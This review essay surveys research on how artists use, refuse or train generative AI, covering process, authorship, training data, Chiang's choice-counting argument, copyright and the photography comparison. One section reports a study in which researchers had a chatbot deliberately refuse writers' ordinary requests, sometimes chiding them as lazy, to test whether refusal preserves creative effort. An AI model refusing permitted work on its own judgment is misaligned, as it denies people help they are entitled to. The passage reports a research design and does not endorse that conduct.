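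The researchers argue that making art and making it accessible become hard to separate. They describe how Alice Sheppard, the founder of the dance company Kinetic Light, worked with two professors and their students to design a ramp as a prop for choreography. Wheelchair ramps are normally considered practical aids, but this one is part of the dance. An outsider sorting a disabled artist's methods into core and supporting tasks could easily get it wrong.

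Disabled artists don't necessarily need AI to make art. *Exploring Use and Perceptions of Generative AI Art Tools by Blind Artists* (2024) is based on interviews with six blind artists who tried AI image tools and talked about the results. They already had artistic practices, including painting, street art and labyrinths. Some disabled people can't use the interfaces of image generators. Bennett and colleagues add that art institutions have often been unwelcoming to disabled people, which better software wouldn't change.

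All four researchers worked at Google, which sells generative AI, and they recruited some participants from a list of people willing to take part in Google's research. But they deliberately included artists who don't use AI.

Disabled artists may also want help with the business side of art. Hayward, Vincenzi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Disabled Visual Artists Use GenAI Tools for Business Administration Tasks?*, call for cheaper AI tools, more accessible interfaces and personal support. Administration is clearly a supporting task, but it can still determine whether someone manages to work as an artist.

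### Feedback instead of pictures

Most image generators produce a finished picture, which many artists want to make themselves. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* reports that beginners often make art to develop new abilities, which gives them another reason to object. In *Artly*, Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026) built a program that comments on an artist's drawing and leaves the changes to the artist.

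The artist uploads an illustration and collects reference pictures, from which the program extracts style tags such as "warm tones" or "realistic anatomy". The artist chooses which tags to keep so that the advice will suit their intended style. The program then comments on anatomy, perspective, composition, rendering and colouring, starting with a summary and going down to step-by-step instructions, such as how to correct the line of the eyes. One version could also generate variations of the artist's picture for reference, watermarked to discourage their use as finished work.

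The researchers asked 38 digital artists to try the program on their own illustrations for about half an hour. The artists were 22 years old on average, and more than half were concerned about AI's effect on the art industry. Afterwards, 20 wrote that the program had made them reconsider their attitude to AI. One had thought that AI "would just steal". Eleven wrote that a program like this did not address their main worries, such as copyright and the replacement of artists. Three made both points.

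These results probably make the program look better than it is. The participants were social media followers of the first author, a professional artist who also made the program's tutorials. People who follow an artist to learn from them are likely to be a friendly audience. Nobody measured whether the artists' drawings improved.

All three participants who called the AI feedback unhelpful rated themselves as advanced or professional artists. One complained that you can't know whether AI understands "what your vision really is". The feedback came from GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared, and a stronger model might have given better advice. Rajabli and colleagues think a stronger model would solve only part of the problem, because experts have very specific intentions that are hard to put into words.

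Artists who use this program still do all the drawing, but they search less for their own mistakes. That search is a core task for artists who discover what a picture is about by correcting it. One participant valued the program because "after staring for hours and hours" at a piece, they could no longer see its flaws. That artist had already studied the piece at length, unlike someone who asks for a list of errors after the first sketch.

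### A chatbot that says no

In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) tried to keep writers doing their own work by having a chatbot refuse their requests. In mid-2025 they asked 22 creative writers, aged 20 to 33, to bring three requests they might really make, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The chatbot first did what the writers asked. Then the researchers instructed it to refuse the same requests in several styles.

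Each refusal explained why the request was inappropriate for AI and what a person could bring to the task that AI couldn't, then suggested three other things to do, such as visiting a park or reading a short story. A humorous version compared one request to asking "a toaster to DJ a wedding", and a critical version accused the writer of laziness.

The writers were more willing to accept a refusal for what they called "creative" tasks, mainly coming up with new ideas, than for "technical" ones such as looking up facts or correcting grammar. Writers in Guo and colleagues' study drew a similar line between core and supporting tasks. One participant thought AI could complete a story but preferred to do it themselves, because otherwise "it is not your stuff anymore".

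The writers disagreed about when a refusal would help. One wanted the chatbot to refuse in every creative process, while another wanted this only during planning. A third thought they might give up more easily if it refused at the very beginning, when their ideas were least clear. A fourth said a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew how to do the task.

Some refusals changed a writer's plans. One writer had been ready to adjust the AI's output, but after a refusal decided to look for other people's experiences first, to make the writing more realistic. However, the writers knew the refusals were coming and had no deadlines. At home, a writer in a hurry could open another chatbot. Qin and colleagues therefore count a refusal as accepted only if the writer is willing to think about it instead of getting around it.

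### Whether the line holds

Artists who refuse to use AI object that work pressure can change which tasks others keep for themselves. Once some people use AI to work faster, managers may shorten everyone's deadlines, as one of Taylor and colleagues' participants predicted, and others then have to give AI more of their work to keep up.

Guo and colleagues' data give this objection some support. Five writers had AI generate or revise whole scenes or chapters, and these included all four writers whom the researchers describe as depending on writing for income. One of the four said, "the more books I put out, the more money I make". Genre may also be part of the explanation, since all four were working on romance novels when the researchers watched them, and AI use differs between genres. But the researchers think AI may become necessary for making a living in some genres.

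Sometimes a client decides which tasks go to AI. One freelancer in Hwang and colleagues' study had a client who supplied AI-generated text and asked for a "human voice". AI did the writing and a person tidied up afterwards, the reverse of the division the writers wanted. The division can also change over the years, as it did for the Chinese painters in Meng and colleagues' study.

One of the four novelists who depend on their writing for income had AI create the main plot of a book in a genre that was new to them, so they could finish it faster. The book felt less like their own, and they decided to use less AI for the next one. This shows that an artist under commercial pressure can choose to take back work they had given to AI. But it is only one case, and the novelist noticed the problem only after handing over too much. The researchers don't report how the next book went.

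Noticing whether a sentence fits one's own style also takes experience. Another of the four said that they could tell at once whether a sentence was one they had "the ability to write", because they had spent years learning the craft. Beginners don't yet have a style to check a sentence against. The more experienced writers in Hwang and colleagues' study worried about this, especially with software that imitates the person using it.

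Writers can change which tasks they give AI under pressure, but also because they change their minds about what they are protecting. A science-fiction writer in Guo and colleagues' study began by treating AI as a tool, came to see it as a "ghostly co-writer", and ended up thinking of ownership as shared. The researchers describe changes like this as writers refining their values through practice. An artist who refuses to use AI could just as well say that the writer had lowered a standard until they could meet it. The writer wasn't entirely sure either, and told the interviewer that "maybe I'm cheating a little bit".

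## Artists who use AI as an artistic medium

Some artists use AI to make things that would not otherwise exist, whereas most writers who let AI draft a chapter could have written one without it. These artists' material is machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples. They choose the images or sounds a model learns from, train the model or tamper with it, and collect its mistakes. Some make art that shows people how these systems work.

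AI saves little work for artists who spend weeks getting a model to run and then sort through its output by hand, so the complaint that it is a shortcut does not fit them well.

### Before prompts

For *Explorers of Unknown Planets*, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2022) interviewed five internationally known artists for about an hour each: Memo Akten, Jake Elwes, Mario Klingemann, Kyle McDonald and Anna Ridler. The study describes a practice that developed before prompt-based systems spread. The artists built their own tools from the latest published research instead of relying on ready-made AI services.

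The researchers call this work crafting, because the artists learned how a model behaves mainly by working with it. McDonald starts with a technique and plays with it until he finds a story he wants to share. Ridler thought people who compile datasets have low status, like craftspeople whose repetitive work goes unsigned, while scientists who publish algorithms are recognized as artists are.

Klingemann described his process in the most detail. In a GAN, one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from the real images in the training data. As training goes on, the first network gets better at producing images that the second classifies as real.

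An artist who trains a model must first decide what to train it on. Klingemann said that too much information in the examples limits the range of results, while too little makes a good picture more of an accident. He looks for an amount that leaves the model "enough freedom to surprise".

Then he starts the training and watches as rough, unclear images become more detailed. After a few hours he estimates whether the model is developing the way he wants. He usually stops the training earlier than an engineer who wanted realistic pictures would, because he likes images between the abstract and the concrete, in which viewers think they see something but can't be sure.

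Klingemann sees deciding when to stop training as the critical moment. He compared it to how Francis Bacon looked for accidents in oil paint. A painter who works over a good accident may destroy it, and Klingemann takes the same risk if he continues training. Afterwards he still has to pick out the good mistakes by hand.

Much of the work is therefore choosing, watching and sorting. The skill is in judging from a blurry image how a few more hours will change it. Klingemann can steer the results but not specify them, and he said the model shows him possibilities he couldn't have imagined at first. The researchers relied only on his description and didn't watch him work.

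### Why they dislike one-click generation

Ridler described a race between software engineers trying to remove a model's mistakes and artists trying to grab and explore them. Some artists who refuse to use AI also like the strange images from early generators, and they share other views with artists who use it.

*Navigating the automation of the arts* (Frątczak, Ochu and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with ten artists, three curators and an arts organiser in the UK in 2022 and 2023. Ten of the 14 also joined focus groups to discuss the first findings. The participants worked with "narrow AI", meaning AI that performs a specific task, such as generating an image. An early report on the same project, *Values, Emotions and Beliefs within Generative AI Arts Practice* (Fratczak, Ochu and colleagues), lists tools ranging from StyleGAN, which generates images in a particular style, to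 TidalCycles, which musicians use to write patterns of sound in live code.

Most of the participants had no interest in fully automating their art. One artist, whom the researchers call Ann, said she disagreed with society's ideology of efficiency and productivity, a view that artists who refuse to use AI might also express. Another, Sam, called the humanoid robot artist Ai-Da "an absolute sham" and thought that people like Harold Cohen had done far better work in the 1980s.

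Some artists preferred small datasets they had made themselves. Eva, who works with sound, wanted to know everything that went into a model so she could analyse what came out. Nick saw making a dataset as an artistic practice in its own right.

Sanchez, Dzhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution*, offer a further reason for disliking prompts. They searched six online galleries for artists who had made work with or about machine learning before 2020, found 124, wrote to 70 and interviewed the 30 who agreed, nearly all of them in late 2024. Two of the artists work as a duo and spoke together, so there were 29 interviews. The questions were open-ended, so a count such as "seven of 29" shows how many artists raised a point, and the other 22 did not necessarily disagree.

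Artists in seven of the interviews said they found prompting restrictive. One said that the interesting part of an image model is the relationship between a picture and its label, and that this relationship is fixed in current models. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), Ridler collected a huge set of tulip photographs by hand and showed them with a video from a model trained on them. She decided what the model would learn about tulips, whereas people who type "tulip" into an image generator rely on decisions others have made.

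Not all of the artists look down on prompts. Nathan, in Frątczak and colleagues' study, could spend hours on Midjourney and be "endlessly fascinated", as long as he forgot that art was his career. One of the artists in *Gardening Frictions in Creative AI* (Kaila, Holzapfel and Jääskeläinen) trained networks on his own images before moving to large general models. He found the change inspiring and compared his work to sowing seeds and growing images in a garden.

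### Training data

The artists in Taylor and colleagues' study described the collection of training data as theft. Artists who work with machine learning are much more divided. In four of Sanchez and colleagues' 29 interviews, artists considered large models unavoidably unethical, because nobody can gather that much data without exploiting people. In three, they held that artists are responsible for how they use a model but not for how a company built it. In three more, artists put creative freedom first. One of them said they too would train a model on all the music in the world if they could download it. These positions account for at most ten of the interviews.

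Training a model on one's own work only partly avoids reliance on existing data. For the master's thesis *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Artistic Practice*, Isosävi (2025) interviewed five Finnish artists, including the digital artist Jenni Pasanen. Pasanen bases most of her pictures on a private model trained on 270 of her works, but she acknowledged that it also builds on existing data, since training it from scratch would have taken months. One of Sanchez and colleagues' interviewees worried that this method, called fine-tuning, gives people the illusion of having trained a model themselves and makes them forget the exploitative one underneath.

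Two of the other Finnish artists were less concerned. Roope Rainisto thought copyright belonged to the physical world. His collectors buy NFTs, blockchain records that they accept as proof that a work came from him. The documentary maker Arthur Franck did not think artists' work should be free to use, but he pointed out that he too had absorbed an enormous number of images and couldn't say which had influenced him.

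All five artists in Isosävi's thesis believed that nobody could stop AI's development, and people who believe this have less reason to refuse to use AI. Teemu Mäki, who works in many art forms, wanted the EU to tax the use of AI in making content and give the money to human artists. Isosävi already knew two of the five and used an AI model for the first analysis of the interviews, so the thesis is better evidence of what the artists said than of the themes it reports.

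### Institutions and complicity

Artists who train AI models need computers that few can afford. Kaila and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, all but one from the Nordic countries, in 2022 and 2023. One artist relied on institutions' servers because buying the equipment would have cost thousands of euros. Technology companies have also funded this art. Sanchez and colleagues report that Google's Artists + Machine Intelligence programme supported about 25 artists. Their own interviewees each received €50 from a Microsoft grant held by one of the researchers.

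Some artists think it is better to stay involved with AI than to leave it to companies. Hannah, a curator in Frątczak and colleagues' study, felt artists should experiment with AI so that its ownership is shared. Liam, an artist, wanted to reveal hidden aspects of digital production because he trusted that people who could see them would make better decisions.

The best example in support of this view is *Ghosts*, by Terence Broad, whom Sanchez and colleagues interviewed. Broad trained Stable Diffusion further until it could no longer generate human bodies properly. Prompts consisting only of a supermodel's name, such as Kate Moss, still produced a recognisable likeness. Artists who refuse to use AI say that these models contain traces of real people, and Broad made those traces visible by altering the model itself.

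*Ghosts* was still made with Stable Diffusion, so people who think it wrong to use such a model at all could object to the work even if they found it revealing. Some of the artists feel this objection themselves. One wondered whether using a "tainted" model for a small part of the process would taint the whole work, and another waited about six months before releasing a piece made with a large model.

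### Losing control of the material

Kaila and colleagues asked artists about "frictions", the difficulties that interrupt the work and sometimes improve it. One pair of artists lost the work they had put into a model when it became unavailable after a business takeover. Another artist waited six months for access to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. After Google changed the prices of its cloud computing service, a composer became reluctant to run experiments that might lead nowhere.

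One artist complained that museums plan exhibitions two or three years ahead, which is too slow for AI, and had started to experiment with other ways of showing work.

Large models are also harder to alter. In seven of Sanchez and colleagues' interviews, artists said they had become less able to alter models as companies moved them onto commercial platforms. One said that someone with a model on their own machine can misuse it in any way they like. The cost of training is another obstacle, and some artists found the newer designs too complicated to understand.

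The artists disagreed about whether losing control is bad. One of Kaila and colleagues' interviewees regretted the loss of craft, and a composer felt obliged to accept whatever came out. Another composer welcomed having to "reduce your ego" and let the process shape the piece. Kaila and colleagues therefore advise developers not to treat every friction as a fault to fix.

Artists commonly complained that AI models tend towards polished images. In 11 of the 29 interviews, artists described a shift from the glitchy, abstract pictures of early models to photorealistic and often predictable ones. Six rejected "fidelity for the sake of fidelity", while three saw new opportunities. The artists blamed the fixed links between words and images and the mass of similar AI pictures online. Franck had the same trouble with Flux, an image model whose results he called "quite slick and a bit dull". He used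 an AI coding program to alter Flux's code and deliberately break it.

Some of this may be nostalgia. One artist compared GANs to vinyl records, and another recalled that GAN pictures had themselves become a cliché. The early models also had a recognisable look, but artists could avoid it by training them on different images, which is much harder with a model that is very expensive to train.

In eight of the interviews, artists said that AI assistants now help with technical work such as code, which used to take weeks. One wondered what would make a piece interesting "if anybody can do it by the click of a button". Artists like Klingemann and Broad make decisions that aren't available through a prompt. This is a stronger defence of their art than its difficulty, which can't be the whole defence if AI is removing it.

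### Suspicion, and what the artists do next

Few people outside the field make this distinction. In six of Sanchez and colleagues' interviews, artists said the public's familiarity with AI products had led to misunderstanding or suspicion of their work. A poet who writes with computer programs now has to explain that this doesn't mean asking ChatGPT for a poem about snow. In five interviews, artists described rejection by others in the art world, and an editorial illustrator said some clients will no longer work with them over the ethics of AI tools. The refusers' campaign against AI images therefore also hurts people who dislike many of the same things.

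Frątczak and colleagues argue that the 14 artists they studied resolve the tension between their values and their enjoyment of AI by focusing on the good their work might do. This fits Liam but doesn't fully account for Nathan, who said he felt anxious, exhausted, threatened, curious and resentful. Most of the artists were publicly funded or self-funded, and some had other income. The researchers note that this gave them more freedom to be critical, and it may also have made it easier to refuse tools they disliked.

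Some of the artists in Sanchez and colleagues' study are adding new tools, while others deliberately ignore them. One has worked for years with a type of algorithm from the 1990s and a graphics card with three gigabytes of memory, and still finds new things to do with them. Two others are thinking of giving up machine learning altogether because of the harm it does. One of them would like to keep some of the techniques without supporting the technologies they consider harmful, but doesn't know whether that is possible.

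## What artists mean by process, and whether AI cuts it short

Artists who refuse AI, artists who use it for a few tasks and artists who train their own models all defend process. Taylor and colleagues contrast process with AI as a shortcut, and other researchers have heard much the same complaint. But "process" can mean at least four things. Some artists mean that they find out what they want to make by making it. Others mean that effort and skill give a work its worth, that making things satisfies and changes them, or that a work carries traces of the person who made it.

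Many artists hold all four views and move between them without noticing. An answer to one may not answer the others. For instance, if image generators became very hard to use well, nobody could call them too easy, but the pictures still wouldn't show the mark of anyone's hand.

### Seven curious artists

Many artists who say that AI would spoil the process have hardly used it. In *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI*, Rajcic, Llano and McCormack (2024) studied seven visual artists who were willing to try it, all of whom said they had volunteered out of curiosity about AI.

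The artists were between 27 and 35, worked with physical materials and had little experience of image generators. Five were tattoo artists, one still an apprentice. Each sent the researchers at least 30 pictures of their work. The researchers wrote a caption for every picture and used the captioned pictures to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 further, so that each artist had a version that could imitate their style. The artists could use their version as much or as little as they liked for two weeks, and then the researchers interviewed them.

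The researchers call their method diffractive analysis and base it on the work of the philosopher Karen Barad. They first grouped the interviews into themes, then looked for artists who contradicted each theme and tried to trace the contradiction to the artists' circumstances. Georgia, who teaches and makes art, wanted the AI to take "a little bit of the lead", since otherwise Georgia might as well do the work alone. Kyle, a tattoo artist with 15 years' experience, wanted exactly what Kyle had pictured, and generated 20 metal flowers without liking any of them. The researchers connect this difference with money, because Kyle makes a living from art and was interested in producing more of it, while Georgia had no such incentive.

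All seven artists preferred their personal version to the ordinary one, but they got little creative satisfaction from prompting and were reluctant to call the pictures their own. Rajcic and colleagues think this came from the way the artists had to work, sending single requests in words from a screen, and had little to do with the quality of the pictures.

The study can't quite establish that, because the pictures also fell short of what the artists wanted. Two weeks is a short time to learn a medium, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already old when the study appeared. A newer model that followed requests closely might have pleased Kyle. It would probably have appealed less to Darien, the apprentice, who said "I'd just rather go and paint than sit at a computer".

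### Finding the idea by making it

Some of the novice artists in *Confrontation or Acceptance* think while they draw. They don't know what they want until they are halfway through, so they have nothing complete to put into a prompt. Researchers interviewed 20 first-year students at the art college of one Chinese university in May and June 2024, online and for about 50 minutes each. The students' subjects included ceramics, textiles and car design.

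The students couldn't step in partway while the program made a picture, and one said the result was hard to change even with Photoshop. Sixteen of the 20 believed the program produced its picture directly, though these systems start from random noise and refine it in many small steps. Knowing this wouldn't have helped the students much, because an artist can't use those steps as a painter uses an underdrawing.

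Andre, an illustrator and tattoo artist in the study by Rajcic and colleagues, had hoped AI would generate ideas, but said "you're still the one that has to input the ideas". Darien seldom gives themselves instructions before drawing and is more likely to start from a mood or a song.

People also find ideas while using AI, which weakens this argument against it. Darien got one of the few pictures they liked by asking for a sheet of tattoo designs "with an image of a poem". One of the Chinese students found it inspiring when AI combined elements in unexpected ways, and the songwriter in Guo and colleagues' study took a title from a phrase ChatGPT wrote.

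An artist could answer that working on an unfinished picture leads to different discoveries than looking at a finished one. In a drawing, a wrong line can show what the next line should be, so the idea and the picture change together. A generated picture arrives with its composition, lighting and details settled, and the artist can mostly take it, reject it or ask for another. Rajabli and colleagues cite two studies in which generative AI didn't make people better at coming up with many different ideas (divergent thinking), though participants in one of them felt that it had helped.

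This objection is to a kind of tool, and developers could address much of it. The researchers who interviewed the Chinese students recommend software that builds a picture in stages, keeps each stage as a layer and lets the user direct it with lines and patches of colour. Such a program would still be generative AI, but the student who thinks while drawing could also do so while using it.

### Effort and skill

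Some of the 20 students thought using AI was lazy. One said that clients pay less for work made with AI because it takes less time, and added, "We also think these works were cheaper." Another sometimes hands in generated pictures when short of time and hopes nobody will notice.

People who use AI for small jobs have similar feelings. Photoshop's Generative Fill lets users select part of a picture and have AI replace or extend it, with or without a prompt. For *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill* (2024), Swift and Chattopadhyay collected posts about the tool from three Reddit forums and DPReview, a photography site, on 28 November 2023. They found 2,666 posts in threads that mentioned the tool and kept the 566 relevant to how it helped or hindered what its users valued.

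The people who posted used AI to remove blemishes and power lines, make stock-style pictures and extend pictures beyond their edges, for example to fit a poster. Almost everybody liked it for extending pictures. One person said that it did 30 minutes' work in 30 seconds, and another that it had cut a ten-hour day to two hours and brought in more money. But others missed the work. One enjoyed retouching, another thought the new method sounded boring, and another felt less accomplishment "because it's just so easy". A hobbyist asked what the point was if a program did everything from the rough idea to the finished piece.

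Effort on its own is a poor measure of worth, however, since a novel can take ten years to write and still be dull. American copyright law doesn't reward effort either. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court rejected the theory that "sweat of the brow" is enough for protection and requires at least a little originality. Artists don't value all effort, and one of the Photoshop users called working with the clone stamp, which copies one part of a picture over another, "a waste of my time". Using AI can also take effort. Students who had used it for a while said it wasn't easy to get a picture they were satisfied with, which contradicted the charge of laziness.

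The claim is stronger when it is about skill, which people usually acquire through effort. Andre realises how much skill went into a piece when looking it over for human errors. People admire a runner for covering a distance that a taxi covers faster. By the same reasoning, someone who has learned to get good pictures from a generator deserves credit for that, but not for being able to draw. Viewers can give the right credit only if they know what the person did, and some of the Photoshop users worried that soon nobody would be able to tell.

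The forum posts show a range of views but not how common each one is. Swift and Chattopadhyay don't report how many of the 566 posts expressed each view, and they couldn't question the posters. People may also be more likely to post when a tool has delighted or annoyed them.

### What making does for the maker

Andre said that in making a piece, "the journey is the best part" and the result is only the icing. Georgia missed the drive and the spiritual expression that usually come with making art. The Chinese students distinguished personal art from art they make for work, and usually didn't want AI for their personal art. One compared the urge to create to hunger.

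For some people, being in a particular place is part of making the work. A Photoshop user wrote that they would want to go to a rainforest for a photoshoot set in one, if they could afford it, for the feeling and inspiration as well as the look. Swift and Chattopadhyay relate this to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that the smells, sounds and air in a place are part of how people perceive the world.

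These are good reasons for such artists not to use AI, but they don't count against other people using it. A designer who needs a picture of a rainforest behind a shampoo bottle, and doesn't want to travel to one, loses nothing by generating it. Some people also enjoy prompting, like the artist in Frątczak and colleagues' study who could spend hours on Midjourney. Enjoyment may come with practice. The Chinese students tended to distrust AI before they used it. When they tried it, its speed astonished them, but they couldn't get what they wanted. Those who went on to master it became more positive. The artists in Rajcic and colleagues' study may have stopped while it was still frustrating.

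The students' case is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because the experienced ones praised AI mostly for speed and quality in work for others. The researchers also think that students who disliked AI were less likely to agree to an interview, so the students they didn't interview may be more negative.

Whether an artist can keep a slow but satisfying method also depends partly on other people. In the study by Rajcic and colleagues, the four professional tattoo artists were the most eager to save time. Christina wanted a button that would turn a drawing into a stencil. Zak thought he would ideally spend the saved hours on leisure, but he expected to make more designs instead, which would put pressure on anyone who draws every stencil by hand for pleasure.

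If making art changes the artist, that matters to other people too, because what artists practise now affects what they can make later. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), the writer Ted Chiang compares students having ChatGPT write their essays to bringing a forklift into a weight room, where the purpose of lifting is exercise. *Holding the Line* (2024), a study of writers' attitudes to AI, found that writers who had spent countless hours on their craft were reluctant to hand over parts of it, while those who wrote for pleasure were more open to AI. The latter were often students who didn't yet identify much with the craft. These students saw AI as a way to learn, and they may be right, but if Chiang is right, they are skipping the exercise they need most.

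### Traces of a person

Zak has a "visceral human response" to a hand-painted sign. Several artists in Rajcic and colleagues' study valued a shaky line or an uneven patch of colour because it revealed something about the person who made it. Alex, a clothing designer, liked the AI's versions of their style but felt "this little distance" between themselves and the pictures.

Chiang makes a similar point in an interview (Erickson 2025, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*). Chiang imagines a machine that produces a deeply moving picture every time somebody presses a button, and doubts that anyone could be enraptured by every picture, because knowing that another press would produce another one would make them all seem disposable. The value of a painting therefore lies partly in what the viewer knows about where it came from.

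But a generator can draw a shaky line too, and if viewers can't tell it from a hand-drawn one, they may be responding to their own belief about the picture. Besides, artists don't always make their respected works themselves. Zak pointed out that many contemporary artists simply give instructions to assistants. Rajcic and colleagues mention a sculptor who made works attributed to Maurizio Cattelan and sued over the credit, but the court dismissed the case.

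The reply is that a trace is a fact about how something was made, whether or not anyone can see it. A family would be right to feel cheated if they learned that a letter from their grandmother was forged, even if it looked exactly like a real one. An artist's assistants also leave traces in the work, which is a reason to add their names to the label.

Artists can also put their own traces into a generated picture by redrawing it. Zak would need to redraw a generated design before it felt like Zak's own. Georgia copied parts of several generated pictures by hand so that they would "stick in my brain". Redrawing restores the handwork and some of the skill, but the generator has already determined much of the composition. This may satisfy an artist who cares about traces, but probably not one who finds ideas by drawing.

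### Counting choices

Chiang's best-known argument is that prompting involves too few choices to make art. In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, quoted by the literary blog The Common Reader, Chiang estimates that someone writing a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, while someone writing a 100-word prompt makes about 100, though Chiang admits this is an oversimplification. If the prompt produces a whole story, something other than the writer has made nearly all the choices in it. In the interview with Erickson, Chiang calls this a "dilution of intention".

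The Common Reader objects that people can prompt repeatedly and that AI makes very different choices depending on the prompt. Suppose a writer sends 40 prompts of 50 words each while producing a 10,000-word story, picks one of three versions each time, and rewrites 3,000 words at the end. At Chiang's rate of one choice per word, and counting each pick as one choice, the writer makes 5,040 choices, compared with 10,000 for writing the whole story without AI.

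| What the writer does | Choices |
|---|---|
| Writes 40 prompts of 50 words | 2,000 |
| Picks one of three versions, 40 times | 40 |
| Rewrites 3,000 words | 3,000 |
| Total | 5,040 |

This is about half as many choices as in an unaided story and 50 times as many as in a single prompt. The total depends heavily on the length of the prompts, and falls to 3,440 if they average ten words. But the writer also left 7,000 generated words unchanged. If the writer read each of those sentences and decided to keep it, that would add several hundred choices.

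Chiang might not count the prompts at all. "When you write, your medium is sentences," he told the Center for Digital Humanities, and the words of a prompt don't appear in the story. By that count, the writer has made little more than 3,000 choices, which is still 30 times as many as a person makes by sending one prompt and using the result. The argument is therefore strong against one-shot generation but much weaker against work that a writer has thoroughly revised.

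Chiang also doesn't object to using AI for brainstorming. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. He settled some decisions this way, but he still wrote every sentence himself, and the method didn't help him finish sooner.

A bigger problem is that a count treats all choices as equal. Deciding halfway through a story that the narrator is lying may affect every page, but it counts as one choice, the same as choosing "the" over "a," which grammar often decides. A count would also rank any long, dull novel above any haiku. Boucher, an artist who writes about AI, quotes a reply to Chiang by the journalist Matteo Wong, who points out that the Dadaists and surrealists worked with chance. Wong argues that making fewer decisions doesn't necessarily mean having less vision.

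An experiment gives another reason not to rely on word counts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people write stories of 150 to 200 words in four ways and rate, from 1 to 7, how much they felt the story belonged to them.

| How people made the story | Average feeling of ownership |
|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 |
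| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Written without AI | 6.29 |

Longer prompts increased people's feeling of ownership, which fits Chiang's argument. But people who wrote a prompt about as long as the story still felt much less ownership than when they wrote the story themselves. They found the two tasks about equally mentally demanding, so effort doesn't explain the gap either. In a second experiment, even longer prompts didn't increase the feeling of ownership further. The participants were paid and took part online, and they could generate each story only once, so the study doesn't show what happens when people choose among versions and revise them.

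The U.S. Copyright Office has had to decide whether prompting makes someone an author. The National Law Review quotes the Office's view that a user who keeps revising a prompt is "re-rolling" the dice. Revising gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over each one. The Office does accept that a person may own creative arrangements or modifications of AI output. This is close to the distinction between one-shot and edited work, although the Office doesn't count prompts or edits.

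The hardest case so far is Jason Allen's. Allen refined a Midjourney image with more than 600 prompts, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Even at five words a prompt, that makes 3,000 choices by Chiang's rate of one per word, but the Copyright Office refused to register the picture. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reported in July that Allen is asking a judge to overturn the refusal. The National Law Review comments that many artists adopt accidents, as Jackson Pollock did with paint. But Pollock could see where the paint had landed and respond on the same canvas, while a new prompt often produces a new picture. Tools that change only one part of a picture reduce that difference.

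### Photography and other earlier tools

Allen has compared Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360, and many defenders of AI art make the same comparison. Critics at first dismissed photography because it was mechanical. In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann describes how photographers gradually won recognition. From about 1885, photographers in a movement called Pictorialism organised societies, periodicals and juried exhibitions, and imitated the styles of painting. In 1910 a museum in Buffalo, New York, held the first photography exhibition at an American art museum. Painters, meanwhile, turned from realism towards abstraction.

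The law accepted photographs sooner. In 1884 a company argued before the Supreme Court that a photograph couldn't be copyrighted because a machine had produced it. The Court disagreed, citing the photographer's work, such as posing the sitter, choosing the costume and drawing out the right expression.

The history of photography gives us good reason to think that a picture can be art even if a machine made it quickly. It also shows that choosing among pictures can be a serious part of the work. *From Creation to Curriculum* (2024) points out that photographers often go through hundreds of pictures to find the final one.

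The comparison works less well for control. The sitter's pose and costume were in the photograph because the photographer had arranged them. A prompt describes what the user wants, and the system supplies the rest. The Copyright Office notes that the system may add unrequested elements or omit requested ones, and that the same prompt may give different results. Chiang says a good tool for artists must be predictable and offer about as many ways to adjust the picture as there are ways for the picture to vary. In Chiang's view, Photoshop comes close and a short prompt doesn't. But developers can add controls, so this difference could shrink.

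Photography took commissions from painters but also created work for photographers. *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation* (2021) warned, before the current image generators appeared, that a system able to respond to language could make art to order, with no artist between the medium and the customer. This difference from photography may persist. The paper also recalls that the camera permanently changed the market for painting and drawing, so an illustrator who hears that AI is only the new photography has no particular reason to feel reassured.

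Photography is also a favorable comparison for generative AI, because it succeeded. Chiang recalls the excitement in the 1980s and 1990s about hyperfiction, stories that readers navigate through links, which never really took off. Chiang also cites scanography, art made with digital scanners, which has remained a niche. Chiang expects generative AI to have about as much potential in creative writing.

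Digital art is a closer comparison than photography in one respect. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) notes that when digital art was new, artists argued over whether it would cheapen or replace the process of making traditional art. *Dream machine* (2026) now describes the Photoshop of 2015 as a craft that its users knew the way a guitarist knows a guitar, and contrasts it with prompting, in which people accept whatever comes back. The person who enjoys retouching is also defending a digital technique. Artists evidently become attached to the difficulties of the tools they learned on, so some of today's objections to AI may fade.

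Some new tools may leave artists less to learn than earlier ones did. Chiang, borrowing an observation from the philosopher Tobias Rees, says that the electric guitar made new kinds of music possible, rather than letting people play the guitar faster. Players still had to practise for years. Chiang doubts that generative AI will ever produce an equivalent. Artists who train or alter their own models, as Klingemann and Broad do, have a fair claim to be an exception.

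### A sceptic and an enthusiast

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, August 2026), a position paper by a group of designers, teachers and researchers, presents the disagreement partly as a dialogue. Two invented characters, the GenAI Skeptic and the GenAI Enthusiast, interrupt the text to argue with each other and with the writers. The paper has no new data, but the writers based both characters on their earlier research and their own work and teaching.

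The paper is about friction, the writers' term for resistance in the work itself, such as when an approach shows its limits halfway through. They think people who meet this resistance repeatedly develop judgment, a largely unspoken ability to tell what a work needs when no rule supplies the answer. A designer gradually learns which lines work by drawing and redrawing a layout, but one who asks AI for a layout gets it already worked out.

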